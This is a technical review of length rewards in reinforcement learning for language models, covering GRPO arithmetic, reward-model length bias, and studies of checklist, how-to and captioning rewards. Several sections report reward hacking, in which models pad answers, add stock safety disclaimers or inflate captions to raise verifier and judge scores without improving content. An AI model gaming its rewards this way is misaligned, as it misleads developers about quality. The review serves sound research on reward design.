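# Length rewards in reinforcement learning for long text and video description

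## How a length term enters reinforcement learning

A length reward is a part of a language model's training score that depends on how long the model's output is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates outputs and the training program adjusts the model according to their scores. Developers add a length reward when essays, or descriptions of images and videos, come out too short or get longer without adding information. Length is the simplest thing to score because a program can count it without a person or another model judging the output, but it is also one of the easiest scores to raise without improving the output.

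### The training loop

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most experiments count length in tokens. In each training step, the program takes a prompt, such as a request to describe a video, and samples several outputs, called rollouts, from the model. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a number, called its reward. The scorer may be a simple rule or a second language model, and it often compares the rollout with a reference text, which is a description or answer written by a person or a stronger model. The program then updates the model to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable.

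Most of the experiments use one version of this loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The method before it, PPO, trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with its siblings. If the rollouts for one prompt have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout i is

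Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token in an output gets the same advantage. If a long description contains one false sentence, training therefore encourages or discourages that sentence just as it does the true ones.

Training for reward alone can move a model far from ordinary prose. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO recipes subtract this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so it doesn't affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues,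 2025), an experiment on very long writing, set the weight to zero, so only the rewards kept the model's style in check.

Length can also affect training without a length reward. The original GRPO objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of length bias. The division weakens the per-token penalty on long bad rollouts. For example, at an advantage of −1, a bad rollout of 100 tokens puts −0.01 on each token, while one of 1,000 tokens puts only −0.001 on each. A change in length during a run therefore does not by itself prove that a length reward caused it.

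### What cancels inside a group

Suppose that each reward is a quality score qᵢ plus a length bonus c, and that every rollout in the group earns the same bonus. The group's mean then contains c as well, and

rᵢ − μ = (qᵢ + c) − (mean(q) + c) = qᵢ − mean(q)

Adding the same bonus to every reward in a group raises the mean by that amount and leaves σ unchanged, so the bonus cancels out of the advantage and has no effect on training. *Shop-R1* (2025) proves more generally that the advantages stay the same when all the rewards in a group are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. A length term therefore affects training only if it differs between rollouts of the same prompt.

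A length term that is constant over a range of lengths cannot distinguish between rollouts that all fall in that range. *VidGuard-R1* (2025), which trains a model to detect AI-generated video, adds 0.1 to the reward when the answer is correct and the response length is between 320 and 512. If all the rollouts for a prompt meet both conditions, their rewards are equal, and *ExTra* (2026) shows that the gradient from the reward is then exactly zero, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. This is harmless because the lengths are already where the designer wanted them. But if all the rollouts are far too long, none gets the bonus, and the length term gives the model no gradient toward shorter responses.

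A sloped length term still gives different scores to rollouts well past the length where it starts to fall. In *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on video reasoning, the length reward falls steadily between 1,596 and 4,096 tokens. Rollouts in the third stage of training average roughly 2,500 to 3,100 tokens, well within that range, so their length scores differ and don't cancel out in the subtraction.

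The weight of a length term can cancel along with the constant. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, work through a group of mathematics answers that are all correct, each with reward 1 − βLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the length under penalty and β its weight. Subtracting the mean removes the 1. The standard deviation is β times that of the lengths, so β drops out of the fraction:

Aᵢ ≈ −(Lᵢ − mean(L)) / std(L)

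*ViRA* (2026) gives an extreme case in which all twelve rollouts in a group are correct and one receives a tiny length penalty. That rollout's advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. A correct answer that runs slightly too long can therefore be discouraged more strongly than a wrong answer in a half-correct group, which gets an advantage of only −1.

How often this problem occurs depends on the scores in each group. Chang and colleagues avoid it by training only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Yet when they trained with ordinary GRPO at two values of β, the smaller value gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller cut in length, so β still affected the results over a whole run. Graded scores for descriptions should tie less often than right-or-wrong marks, but a milder form of the problem remains because length decides the ranking when the quality scores in a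 group are nearly equal.

### Two ways to combine rewards

A length term almost never works alone, and its effect depends on how the designer merges it with the rest. With a quality score q and a length score ℓ, the common recipe adds first and normalises the sum:

Aᵢ = (qᵢ + ℓᵢ − mean(q + ℓ)) / std(q + ℓ)

The alternative normalises each score within the group and then adds:

Aᵢ = (qᵢ − mean(q)) / std(q) + (ℓᵢ − mean(ℓ)) / std(ℓ)

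Under the first recipe, the score with the larger spread has more influence on the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated scores and large groups, the correlation between a score and the advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For example, if a length score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across rollouts and a quality score has one of 0.1, the correlations are about 0.95 and 0.32, so the model learns mostly from the length score. Normalising each score before summing makes both correlations 0.71. In the paper's translation experiment, a model trained on the sum of an accuracy score and a Japanese readability score ended up writing no Japanese, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability.

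Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other earns both. Liu and colleagues then trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. For the smallest model, accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 23.1% with the summed reward and 29.4% with separate normalisation, against 29.8% before training. The gaps were smaller for the larger models, and the summed reward did slightly better on some tests. For long writing, *LongWriter-Zero* averages separately normalised advantages. For captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, also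 normalise each reward before combining them.

It follows from the *ViRA* arithmetic that separate normalisation removes the effect of a bonus's size. If eleven of twelve descriptions earn a length bonus and one misses it, the length part of that one's advantage is −3.32, whether the bonus was 1 or 0.01. If the rewards were summed before normalisation, a bonus of 0.01 would be negligible next to real differences in quality. The designer has to restore proportion by weighting the normalised parts, but the weights give only coarse control. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 and saw little change in the share of over-long answers. On the AIME problems, that share clearly rose only at 0.25.

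Giving the length reward only for correct answers, as *VidGuard-R1* does, made control of length steadier. An essay has no correct answer, so the condition for essays has to be a threshold on some quality score. Even with such a condition, a length term can turn training against correct answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers, in which a discount for length reduces the rewards of the correct ones to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer still has a higher reward than any wrong one, but its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it.

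### Coverage, precision and length

In descriptions and essays, unlike in a multiple-choice answer, length is tied to content. Researchers usually measure the content with two fractions. Ye and colleagues split the model's caption and a reference caption into single assertions and compute

coverage = reference assertions that the caption conveys / all reference assertions

precision = correct assertions in the caption / all assertions in the caption

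Coverage is also called recall. Their precision also requires that one could point to the thing in the image. Suppose the reference holds 20 facts. A caption with five assertions, all correct and all in the reference, has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. A caption with 30 assertions, of which 24 are correct and 16 match the reference, scores 0.8 on both. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines coverage over every relevant true fact, which would be ideal, but nobody has a list of those facts. A reference text is used instead, so a true detail that the reference omits does not count toward coverage.

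Rewarding only coverage or only precision pushes length in a predictable direction. A coverage reward favours long outputs because more text can only add to coverage. A precision reward favours short ones because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a single correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without a mistake, and both answers have perfect precision. A model that stops early can keep to the statements most likely to be true. If every statement were equally likely to be true, length would not change the expected precision. *EVA-Cap* (2026) shows the effect of a precision reward in video captioning. Adding a precision term to a coverage reward shortened the captions and reduced the total number of hallucinations (statements that the video does not support), but the captions missed more of the content. Relative to length, hallucinations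 rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.9.

*CaptionQA* (2025) measures how useful a caption is by having a language model answer multiple-choice questions about an image from the caption alone. Increasing the average caption length from 21 to 317 words brought a mean gain of 33.8%, while a further increase to 471 words added 0.35%. These are averages over models that were given different prompts, not trained for length, and the length at which the gains level off will vary with the images and questions. Still, a reward that gave equal credit for every word would credit the last 150 words as much as any other 150.

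Surplus words can also make a caption worse. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) shows a 106-word caption and a 395-word caption of the same image that answer the same questions. The longer one adds headers and a closing summary, and its precision is 94.1%, compared with 100% for the shorter one. This is a single selected example, and the broader evidence is mixed. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites work in which longer captions contain more hallucinations, while *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) finds that the late part of a caption more often becomes generic than false. A precision reward would catch false statements but might miss generic ones.

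A request for an essay may also specify its length, in which case a 900-word reply to a request for 3,000 words fails, however good it is. But a model can reach a word count by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so Wu and colleagues penalise repetition alongside their length reward. Chen and colleagues prefer to count correct facts, since false statements also lengthen an answer. However, a model can raise that count with facts that don't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

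### Answer length and reasoning length

Many current models write a reasoning trace before the answer, with markers separating the two, and the reader may want only the answer. A length term can apply to either part or to both, and published results often concern the trace. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) and *ToolRL* (2025) count only the text between the reasoning markers, and *Video-R1* (2025) uses its length reward to keep a video model's reasoning from shrinking. None of these length terms rewards a longer description.

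Length rewards affect reasoning traces and descriptions differently. Chang and colleagues found that, in mathematical traces, 39.8% of the text in correct solutions and 42.5% in incorrect ones came after the final answer first appeared. Most of this text re-checked a settled answer, so a length penalty can remove it without changing the answer. A description has no such section because every sentence is part of the product, so cutting one removes either content or padding. Success in shortening or lengthening traces is therefore weak evidence about descriptions.

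### Families of length term

In the table, L is the length of the output, or of whichever part of it the designer measures.

| Family | Typical form | What sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Rises or falls in step with L, often up to a cap | A constant |
| Fixed window | Bonus if L lies between a and b | Two constants, the same for every example |
| Fixed ceiling | Flat up to c tokens, falling beyond | One constant |
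| Reference-relative | Depends on L divided by the reference text's length | The reference text |
| Prompt-specific | Highest at or near a length chosen for the request | The request, or an estimate made from it |
| Scheduled | Target, weight or sign changes during training | The training step or the model's progress |
| Content budget | Allowance grows with the content to be covered | The number of facts or checklist items |

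Real designs combine these types. *Read Before You Use* (2026) uses a penalty that behaves like a ceiling but takes its threshold from the reference answer. The penalty is zero up to twice the reference answer's length, then grows steadily to −0.5 at four times that answer's length and stays there. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) first rewards long reasoning, then penalizes it once training has converged. The cancellation rule applies to every row of the table. A reference text or a request gives each prompt its own target, but all the rollouts for that prompt share it, so the target has an effect only if their lengths earn different scores.

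## Length as the only reward: question answering and dialogue in 2023

By 2023, researchers knew that training chat models with reinforcement learning made their answers longer, and most papers dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone. In their most direct test, they replaced the learned reward model with a reward computed only from the number of tokens. The resulting models did about as well in simulated preference tests as models trained with the learned reward.

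### The set-up

The experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. People, or some substitute for people, then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

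P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Finally, PPO trains the fine-tuned model to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty, which Singhal and colleagues weighted at 0.04.

The experiments used three public datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which human raters compared long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, and upvotes determine which answer counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, one from a prompt for a good reply and the other from a prompt for a bad one. All policy and reward models started from Llama-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

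PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack average is at the sampling limit of about 256 tokens, so those answers would probably have been longer without it. All these outputs are short compared with the essays and video descriptions that developers now use length rewards for.

### Gains at equal length

The reward could have risen because the answers improved and happened to get longer. To check, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Suppose answers of 120 tokens always score 0 and answers of 220 tokens always score 1. If training only lengthens the answers from 120 to 220 tokens, the mean reward rises by 1 but the gain within each bucket is zero.

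On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall and by about 0.02 within buckets, which is 2.0% of the gain. That share was 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. It may be higher on Stack partly because the answers were already close to the sampling limit before PPO and had little room to grow.

This method only works on buckets that contain outputs from both before and after training, and WebGPT and Stack had few of these. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the KL weight tripled to 0.12, which kept the WebGPT lengths closer together. The shares were 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack, so the pattern held. But the analysis can't distinguish padding from content. If an answer gains 60 tokens because it now covers a second cause of the problem, it moves to a higher bucket and the analysis counts its extra reward as a length effect.

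### A reward that only counts tokens

For the length-only experiment, the reward of an output y was

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. With L = 156, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 earns 1 and one of 200 earns 0.72. The falling half may have had little effect on two of the datasets. Standard PPO training cut rollouts off at 156 tokens on WebGPT and at 256 on Stack, and if the length-only runs kept those limits, the reward there amounted to "longer is better". Any string of the right length earns full marks, so only the KL penalty discouraged nonsense.

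The table gives each model's average length and its win rate against the fine-tuned model on 500 held-out prompts.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
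| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the length-only reward and the learned reward are effectively tied on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers were about half as long as those from standard PPO.

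The last two rows are controls. In the longest-of-eight control, the researchers sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest, with no further training. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only model's but won only about half the time. Dropping the KL penalty also produced longer answers and lower win rates. Extra length alone was therefore not enough to improve win rates on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. It heavily penalizes repetitive text, which is improbable under the fine-tuned model, so the model may have reached the target length by adding description instead. On Stack, every method that reached about 250 tokens won 57–59% of the time, so length alone could explain the whole improvement.

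### Whether the judges favour length

The win rates came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that imitates human raters with twelve differently configured annotators built on OpenAI models of the time. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may themselves favour long answers, so they rely more on their other measurements. The longest-of-eight control partly checks for this bias. If the annotators had simply rewarded length, the longest samples should have won clearly on WebGPT and RLCD, and they didn't. But a model's longest sample may also be its most rambling, so a preference for length could have made up for lower quality.

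Results from later tests of language models as judges vary by model. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. When they held every summary to 10% of its article's length, the share fell to 57%. Some of the wins in the first comparison may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more.

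*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two possibilities by testing padded answers and truncated answers. Three of its five judges favoured the padded answer, one favoured the shorter answer and one was nearly neutral. All five preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length preference in 21 judges, but it tested them on one benchmark with one rubric and warns against generalising from the result. Both papers studied newer models, so their results can't establish how biased the 2023 annotators were.

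Evaluators have since begun to correct for length. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, has a length-controlled version that estimates the win rate after removing the judge's preference for long answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the correction raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Attempts to hold length down

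Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop outputs from growing longer while keeping the learned reward. This table shows win rates against standard PPO, so a rate below 50% means the method did worse than standard PPO.

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| KL weight tripled | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
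| Rewards rescaled by running mean and spread | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long outputs omitted | 127 tokens, 48% | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Length penalty | Did not converge | Did not converge | 72 tokens, 44% |

To omit long outputs, the researchers replaced any rollout above a threshold with another from the batch. For the length penalty they changed the reward to

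R′ = R + (1 − len/N) · σ

where N is the fine-tuned model's average length and σ is a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation. On WebGPT, N was 100, so an answer of 100 tokens kept its score and one of 200 tokens lost a full standard deviation. Training then failed on two of the three datasets, in the sense that the reward stopped rising. The researchers take this as further evidence that length was most of what PPO had been optimising.

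The size of the penalty may also have been wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that removing the link between reward and length requires knowing their covariance, which shifts as the model's outputs change. A penalty scaled only by the spread of the rewards can therefore be too weak or too strong at different stages of training. They used a hand-tuned constant instead and found that it helped, though less than correcting the reward model.

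Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the fine-tuned model and earned less reward than standard PPO. On WebGPT, though, two of the changes cut the answers by more than 100 tokens and won 48% and 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, as scored by simulated judges.

### How the reward model comes to favour length

The preference data only mildly favor longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's score correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

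To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little about which answer was better. When the difference was large, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of the pairs the model got confidently wrong. Length was one of the few patterns the model could learn easily.

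The researchers then balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The results varied widely:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.
- On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and they beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

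The Stack result shows that a learned reward can improve answers without lengthening them, at least in the opinion of the simulated judges.

PPO itself did not cause the lengthening. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened outputs on all three datasets. The scores of a harmlessness reward model correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen the answers, presumably because a refusal is short and harmless. Whether outputs grow or shrink depends on which qualities earn reward, and checklist rewards can also make them grow.

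### Taking length out of the reward model

Several groups responded by building reward models in which a separate component absorbs the effect of length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large network and a small one together on the preference data. They added noise to the small network's input to obscure the meaning, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length, and used only the large network during PPO. For one base model, average output length rose from 513 to 586, compared with 689 under an ordinary reward model. The correlation with length shrank but did not disappear. In a small human evaluation, the new model's answers had a 57% win rate against those of ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. This evidence is useful because Singhal and colleagues did not use human raters.

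*ODIN* trains one network with two outputs whose sum has to predict human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* discards the length output before reinforcement learning. At equal answer lengths, models trained this way scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct an existing reward model without retraining it. They plot reward against length for a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve b through the points, and subtract it when comparing two answers:

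corrected difference = (r₁ − r₂) − (b(len₁) − b(len₂))

The method raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. It assumes that true quality does not, on average, depend on length. That is doubtful for descriptions, because a longer caption usually covers more of the scene, up to some point. Subtracting the whole curve would then remove credit for content as well as for padding.

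In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore overcorrect long answers, because it assumes the score keeps rising at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues alternated between fitting this curve and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with it.

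Correcting the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the average alone would not have revealed the length bias. When the corrected model was used to label data for DPO, the trained model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The researchers did not test the correction with PPO, citing the amount of computation required, and they acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

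### Corrections that fail during training

Newer reward models are still biased by length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded, while several recent ones did worse, apparently because of overcorrection. Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two versions without a significant loss of accuracy elsewhere.

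A correction can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied the curve-fitting method of Huang and colleagues to the same five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure is a poor measure of the pressure on length during training.

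Training can amplify even a modest length preference. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which uses a learned score for mathematics, finds that the model follows whatever length preference remains in the score after correction, and that the strength of the correction determines whether this favours longer or shorter answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3-8B with one of the recent reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise padding in mathematics, but the average answer to general chat prompts still doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward model can evidently penalise length on one kind of prompt and encourage it on another.

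In their tests, subtracting a length penalty from the reward made the model shorten its answers rapidly at the expense of the task. Li and colleagues multiplied the reward instead:

R′ = R / (1 + α · len / mean length of the group)

With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A bad answer earns little reward to begin with, so the model gains little by shortening it. With this rule, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and it scored 92.8 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 90.6 for ordinary GRPO.

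A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a smaller chat model with the same reward model, but subtracted an amount proportional to the token count from the reward. As they strengthened the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, open-question accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that expressing doubt takes extra tokens, which the penalty discourages, and reward models already tend to score confident answers more highly.

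## Outputs that grow without a length term: checklists, instructions and captions

A reward can lengthen outputs even if it doesn't measure length and isn't derived from preference data. If it counts how many desired items an output contains, extra text can add another item and seldom invalidates one already there.

### Checklists for medical and science answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist, or rubric. A second model, the verifier, decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was

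R = weight of the satisfied items / weight of all items

In the medical run with the more accurate of two verifiers, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To find out which items were associated with this growth, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 of them by what they require. Some require an answer to include something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, while others require it to avoid something, such as false statements or invented eligibility criteria.

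| Requirement | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.525 |
| Something must be absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

The biggest improvement, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on items that require a safety disclaimer, which can be added to the end of almost any medical answer.

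The correlations cover 500 prompts at eight points in training. Mahmoud and colleagues first subtracted each prompt's average so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. But length and the presence items both rose during training, and the subtraction does not remove that trend. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate. The researchers state that they have not established causation, and they suggest reweighting the checklists as a next step. Comparing long and short answers from the same point in training would also help.

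The verifier's accuracy also seems to affect how much answers grow. Medical answers grew 4.1-fold with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, and 2.8-fold with the stronger one. Science answers grew 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. One such mistake was crediting an answer that touched on the right topic without making the required point, which a model can exploit by mentioning more topics.

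Three frontier models judged whether the longer answers from the medical run with the stronger verifier were better than the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the checklist, they scored the trained model higher on completeness (5.63 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale) but lower on factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85) and conciseness (2.80 against 5.71). For this comparison, they had been instructed to score conciseness and to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which biased it against the kind of answer that training had produced.

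The longer answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the presence items (−0.008). This suggests that most of the additional errors came from making more claims. Answers also grew longer on questions outside the training set. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, they grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall score without a checklist fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

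### How-to instructions

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write procedures, such as how to check a car seat as airline baggage. The prompt gives the goal, any resources and the exact number of steps. A judge model with eight billion parameters compares the result with a procedure from the web. It awards 1 if it finds no critical failure, meaning a flaw that would keep the reader from reaching the goal, and 0 otherwise. Omissions and severe vagueness count as failures, and adding words can fix both.

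The main training runs added a reward for correct numbering of the steps and a reference-relative length term. If r is the output's length in tokens divided by the reference's, the length term is

1, if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2

exp(−5 · (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8), otherwise

An output within 20% of the reference's length earns full marks. One 1.34 times as long as the reference earns 0.42, and one 1.53 times as long earns 0.13. For two models, Chang and colleagues also ran the training without this term. The scores below are the percentage of 7,000 test procedures in which the judge found no critical failure. The references average 97 tokens.

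| Model | Before training | Trained with the length term | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 at 98 tokens | 54.41 at 130 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 at 97 tokens | 67.00 at 149 tokens |

Because the prompt fixes the number of steps, the growth probably came from longer steps.

Chang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as length hacking, meaning that the models raised the reward by changing length without improving the output. As evidence, they report that in early experiments the judge could score a procedure higher after it was rewritten in more words, although they had tried to add no new information. They also fitted a regression to the outputs of seven models, controlling for topic, number of steps and number of resources. Each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing.

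That association is strong enough to account for the whole gap. Qwen3-8B's outputs grew from 1.00 to 1.53 times the reference length, an increase of 53 percentage points. If the odds of passing rose by 1.5% with each point, compounded, the pass rate would go from 48.6% to about 68%, and the actual score was 67.00. The same calculation gives about 56% for Qwen3-4B, which scored 54.41. Qwen3-8B, with only eight billion parameters, also came suspiciously close to GPT-5, which scored 67.99 on the same benchmark.

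The rewriting experiment makes some length hacking likely, but nobody has shown how much of the 18-point difference it explains, and the regression cannot separate padding from useful detail. Common failures in the procedures include missing times, quantities and temperatures. One recipe for glazed nuts failed because it left out the cooking times and heat settings. A model that learned to supply such details would write longer steps and deserve a higher score. Human readers could settle the question by checking the longer procedures for failures. Chang and colleagues label the runs without the length term as preliminary, and they had outside judges re-score only the runs with it. The gains in those runs held up. Qwen3-8B improved by 8.8 points when scored by GPT-5 and 8.0 when scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 10.1 when scored by the judge used in training.

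### Captions that have to answer questions

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, set out to avoid rewards that favour verbose or terse captions. They worried that a judge model's taste in style would distort training, so they replaced its opinion with a test. The captioning model describes an image, and a text-only model, which never sees the image, answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption. The caption's reward is

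R = questions answered correctly / questions asked

A large vision model wrote the questions. The researchers kept only those that a smaller vision model answered correctly with the image and wrongly without it, so that guesswork and general knowledge would not be enough to answer them. They also shuffled the answer options each time, in case the text-only model favoured one position.

The captioning model has no access to the questions, so its safest strategy is to state everything that a question might concern. Mentioning that a frisbee is red helps if a question is about its colour and doesn't lower the reward otherwise. Even a false detail lowers the reward only if it affects an answer. The only natural limit on length is that the text-only model might answer less accurately from a very long caption.

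Ye and colleagues compared the published model, CapRL-3B, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the base model it was trained from. CapRL-3B's captions had an average length of 403, against 131 for the base model. CapRL-3B scored higher on the question-answering benchmark CaptionQA, with 82.6 against 70.0. It scored lower on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs by preference, with −50.6 against −34.0. They attribute the lower score to a reward based only on question answering, which they say produces overlong captions that read badly.

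The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, since training may also have changed the style of the captions. It also comes from researchers testing a competing method. The CaptionQA gain is unsurprising because the benchmark closely resembles the training reward. But the additional text was not all padding, since CapRL-3B also improved from 43.3 to 48.6 on DCScore, which measures both the correctness and the completeness of captions. A successor, CapRL++, adds a token limit.

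Without a length term, captions can also shrink, depending on the other rewards. Ye and colleagues reward precision, coverage and fluency, and control length by withholding the fluency reward from captions of the wrong length. When they removed only the length control, the average caption length fell to 81, compared with 131 for the base model. They suspect that the model was avoiding mistakes by writing less. Removing the fluency reward also removed the length control, and captions grew to 375. Precision and coverage rewards have opposite effects on length, but the two runs show that these effects are not guaranteed to balance.

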